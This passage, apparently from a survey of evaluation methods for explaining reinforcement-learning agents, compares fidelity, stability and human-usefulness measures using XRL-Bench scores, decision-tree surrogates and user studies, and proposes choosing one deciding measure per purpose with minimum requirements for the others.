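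These correlations are weak evidence, though, because each compares only seven explainers. Two random rankings of seven items have a correlation of at least 0.79, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, and only two of the twelve correlations above are that large. A rough 95% interval for the 0.21 correlation in Cart Pole is −0.65 to 0.85, and leaving out TabularSHAP alone raises the correlation to 0.71. Some ranks also depend on tiny differences. In Cart Pole, the PGI scores of the three gradient-based explainers are within 0.004 of each other.

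Xiong and colleagues report the better of two feature orderings for each measure, so an explainer's AIM and PGI scores may be based on different orderings. This could make the two measures look more similar or less similar than they are.

Larger comparisons outside reinforcement learning also find mixed agreement. *DocXEval* (2026) correlated the rankings from different fidelity measures for explanations of models that read documents. Five measures agreed strongly, but two had no correlation with any of the others. The scores from those two also did not differ significantly between explainers, so the measures may be noisy. An evaluator can check for this by running a measure twice with different random seeds. If the two runs rank the explainers differently, disagreement with another measure means little.

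Pooling results can overstate how well measures agree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores an explanation by how well a simple predictor built from it reproduces the model's output. This score's correlation with an established fidelity measure was 0.63 overall, but 0.45 within a single combination of dataset, model and data split. The second figure is the relevant one when choosing an explainer for a particular agent.

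### The stability scores in XRL-Bench

These are the RIS scores behind the ranks, where lower is more stable:

| Explainer | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Flappy Bird | Dunk City Dynasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 30.73 | 2.65 | 11.40 | 1.02 |
| DeepSHAP | 21.10 | 2.62 | 7.36 | 1.26 |
| GradientSHAP | 18.52 | 3.13 | 10.73 | 1.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.71 | 2.80 | 10.34 | 1.47 |
| SARFA | 54.19 | 6.41 | 10.42 | 1.07 |
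| Perturbation saliency | 54.69 | 4.88 | 11.94 | 1.36 |
| TabularLIME | 34.06 | 2.87 | 14.69 | 1.90 |

Xiong and colleagues' summary of these results, which ranks DeepSHAP as the most stable, followed by integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, doesn't match the table in every environment. In Dunk City Dynasty, TabularSHAP comes first, SARFA second and integrated gradients sixth of seven. In Cart Pole, integrated gradients comes first and DeepSHAP third. Xiong and colleagues also describe the stability of perturbation-based explainers as unsatisfactory, although SARFA, which ranks second in Dunk City Dynasty, is one of them.

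DeepSHAP has the best average rank over the four environments, at 2.0. Integrated gradients and TabularSHAP tie for second at 3.0, ahead of GradientSHAP at 4.0. Averaging the raw scores instead puts integrated gradients first and TabularSHAP fourth, because the Cart Pole scores are large enough to dominate the average. So even with a single measure, the winner depends on whether one averages ranks or raw scores. For someone with one agent to explain, the scores from the most similar environment are probably more useful than either average.

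### A conflict that better measurement can't remove

Some conflicts between scores are real. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are collinear (they rise and fall together), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once.

Suppose the delivery robot's state includes both the battery's charge and its voltage, which carry nearly the same information. Each time an engineer retrains the robot, the network is equally likely to rely more on either one. An explainer that reports this correctly will rank the two features in opposite orders in about half of all pairs of training runs. Always ranking charge first would make the explainer stable, but wrong for about half of the networks. An explainer can avoid both problems by giving up completeness and reporting the two features as tied. Averaging the attributions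 over many retrained networks tends to produce this tie.

The theorem concerns stability across trained models, so it matters little to an engineer inspecting the one robot in service, who can give up that kind of stability and keep fidelity. It matters more to someone who wants to draw conclusions about the task from several agents. For that person, an unstable ranking of charge and voltage is a reason to group the two features, but not necessarily to reject the explainer.

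### Fidelity against size

Larger surrogates usually match the agent better, up to a point. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* varied the maximum depth of the trees that imitate its drones:

| Maximum depth | Agreement rate | Internal nodes per tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | At most 1,023 |
| 12 | 95.4% | At most 4,095 |
| 15 | 97.9% | About 1,800 |
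| 20 | 98.3% | About 4,200 |

The paper gives node counts only for the two deepest trees. The first two entries are the maximum number of nodes possible at each depth.

Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 adds about 2,400 tests and gains 0.4 percentage points. This is less than the 1.2-point variation the researchers report at depth 15, so the gain may not be real. Checking the safety properties also took 71% longer with the deeper trees. Extra nodes can fail to help at all, as the power-grid tree agreed with its agent more often than a forest nearly a thousand times its size.

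Whether such a tree still counts as an explanation depends on whether someone needs to understand one decision or the whole policy. A reader can follow a single decision in at most 20 comparisons, even in the depth-20 tree, but reading the whole tree is impractical. At ten seconds per test, a person would need five hours to read the depth-15 tree once and nearly 12 for the depth-20 tree, and each drone has its own tree. A surrogate stops explaining the policy when readers can answer questions about the policy no better with the surrogate than without it. The tree size at which this happens varies between readers, but an evaluator can find it for a given group by testing people on trees of increasing size.

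The researchers seem to accept this. They call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors read small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes, found by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. This is sensible, but the 97.9% agreement between tree and network may not hold within a subtree. About 7% of the disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells, which amounts to 0.15% of all states. If drones came that close in 1% of states, the tree would disagree with the network in about 15% of them. The paper doesn't report how common such states are, so an auditor would have to measure agreement there separately.

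A bigger tree wouldn't make the safety results certain either. The paper proves that the network's chance of a dangerous event is at most the tree's chance plus the disagreement rate times the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, the second term is 4.2, so the bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a collision risk below 1%, given 0.3% for the tree, disagreement would have to fall below 0.0035%. A tree of depth 20 reduces it only to 1.7%. The researchers therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes, which provides much better evidence than adding another few thousand nodes to the tree would.

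Better features improved the trees' agreement with the networks more than greater depth did. Trees with a maximum depth of 15 agreed with the networks in only 78.2% of states when they used the drones' raw observations, but in 97.9% when they also used features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in radio range. It makes sense to try describing the state with different features that the reader understands before accepting a tree too large to read.

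### Fidelity against human understanding

A study can show that fidelity and understanding conflict only if it measures both on the same explanations, and few do. Qian and colleagues report agreement, return and a user study in one paper, but their participants saw only one surrogate, so the study has no user ranking to compare with the rankings by agreement and return.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* comes closer. A language model explains the actions of robots in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. One version of the explanation is based on the path that the current state takes through a surrogate tree. Another is based on recorded states and actions, and a third on neither. A human expert checked whether each explanation identified the robot's goal, and GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict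 the robot's next action. For robots that give priority to rescue and were about to complete a short-term goal, the results were:

| Basis of the explanation | Goal identified | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 100% | 40% |
| Recorded states and actions | 75% | 75% |
| Neither | 95% | 65% |

In this situation, the path-based explanations were the most accurate but the least useful for prediction. The researchers suggest that the path contains only the rules behind the current action, which are little help in predicting what comes next once that action completes the goal. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, and in most other situations the path-based explanations were best on both measures. Still, this result is direct evidence that a correct explanation of one action may not help predict the next.

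The researchers also tested 29 people. The odds of correctly predicting the robot's next action were about 14 times as high with path-based explanations as with those based on recorded states. That would correspond to a rise from 40% to 90% correct, though with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 33. Yet participants showed no clear preference for the path-based explanations. In interviews, some said the state-based explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much.

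The path-based version raised the odds only about fourfold compared with no explanation. The two ratios suggest that the explanations based on recorded states left people worse off than no explanation did, although the study didn't test this directly. Participants also couldn't reliably detect false statements in the explanations. A designer who relied on preference would have had no reason to reject explanations that may have done harm.

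*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared the scores of attribution methods for image classifiers on deletion, insertion and a third fidelity measure with how much the methods helped people in practice. All three measures predicted usefulness poorly. Rachum and colleagues cite a similar result from AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark for finding hidden behaviours in language models, where tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to help an AI investigator.

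Other comparisons are only between separate studies. SARFA came second of seven on both PGI and RIS in Dunk City Dynasty, while the people who used it in the study by Towers and colleagues did no better than chance. These results are consistent with a conflict between automated tests and user performance but don't establish one, because the game, the agent and the implementation all differed, and the users had to identify an agent's long-term goal from maps meant to explain single actions. Researchers would still need to score each saliency map for fidelity and then check whether people do better with the higher-scoring maps.

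*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) criticises earlier work that validated an agent's saliency maps against human eye-tracking. Agreement with people isn't evidence of fidelity, whether the comparison is with eye-tracking data or with the chess experts' choices of pieces.

### What a single total hides

Faced with several rankings, a researcher may want to combine them. Adding up the ranks for AIM, PGI and RIS in Dunk City Dynasty puts two explainers level:

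| Explainer | AIM rank | PGI rank | RIS rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularLIME | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| SARFA | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

TabularLIME is near the top for fidelity but last for stability, while SARFA is stable but second to last on the masking test. Doubling the weight on AIM puts TabularLIME ahead by 12 to 16, and doubling the weight on RIS puts SARFA ahead by 12 to 17. The right weights depend on what the explanation is for and can't be determined from the data. The total alone doesn't show that the ranking depends on which weights were chosen.

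A total score also lets a strength offset a failure that should rule an explainer out. A constant explanation would get full marks for stability, and if that measure had enough weight, it could beat an explainer that had learned something about the agent. Correlated measures distort the total less obviously. Including both PGI and PGU, for example, effectively counts the noise test twice.

### Choosing measures by purpose

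It is better to base the decision on one measure and set minimum requirements for the others. The table shows a suggested way to do this for each of four common purposes.

| Purpose | Deciding measure | Minimum requirements | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent | Return and rate of dangerous events with the surrogate in control | Small enough for the checks the operator needs | The agent taking its likeliest action; a simple hand-written policy |
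| Find faults | Share of planted faults found or repaired | Fidelity better than chance in the affected states | The same task without the explanation |
| Audit the agent | Fidelity in the states the audit concerns | The auditor can follow it; refitting doesn't change the conclusion | Majority action or random feature ranking; testing the agent directly |
| Help a user predict the agent | Accuracy of people's predictions in new states | Fidelity in those states; people are willing to use it | No explanation; always naming the most common action |

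The evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the purpose, the deciding measure and the minimums before seeing any scores.
2. Discard every explanation that misses a minimum or fails to beat the baselines.
3. Rank the rest by the deciding measure, with margins of error.
4. If the margins are too wide to separate the best candidates, report a tie and choose the one that is simplest or cheapest to use.

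Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the delivery robot ever delivers below 10% battery. One tree agrees with the robot in 98% of its normal states but in only 70% of simulated states below 10%. A second tree agrees in 95% of normal states and 99% of the low-battery states. If the auditor had set a minimum of 90% for normal states, both trees would qualify and the auditor would choose the second, even though the first has the higher overall agreement rate. The auditor should still run the robot itself in the low-battery states, because the 1% where the second tree disagrees with the robot could contain the deliveries the audit is meant to find.

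Rachum and colleagues predict that, in their planned benchmark, the best explainer for finding a fault will depend on the fault. They intend to test this by shuffling the explainers' labels within each fault and checking whether the real pattern of successes and failures is stronger than the shuffled ones. If they are right, no explainer will be the overall winner even when a single measure is used to compare them, and a developer would do better to keep two or three that expose different problems.

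Automated scores are least useful for judging explanations meant to help a user predict the agent. These explanations still need a minimum level of fidelity, because people who learn an unfaithful explanation well will make confident mistakes in the states where the explanation is wrong.

When rankings differ, a paper should report every score along with the settings that could have changed it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. For masking tests, the settings include the fill value, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms that the ranking of explainers in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to it. If changing the fill value reverses the ranking, there is a problem with the test, and its scores can't yet establish which explainer is more faithful.

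If two fidelity measures still disagree, an evaluator can try both on an agent for which the correct explanation is known. Dai and colleagues define ground truth fidelity for models with explicit weights as the share of an explanation's top k features that are also among the model's top k. For an agent with the score 3a − 2b + 0.5c and inputs on the same scale, a and b have the largest weights by absolute value, so an explanation that names a and c scores 0.5. The evaluator can then check which measure gives higher scores to explanations with higher ground truth fidelity. A measure that fails on such a simple agent deserves little trust on a neural network, although passing doesn't guarantee that it will work there.
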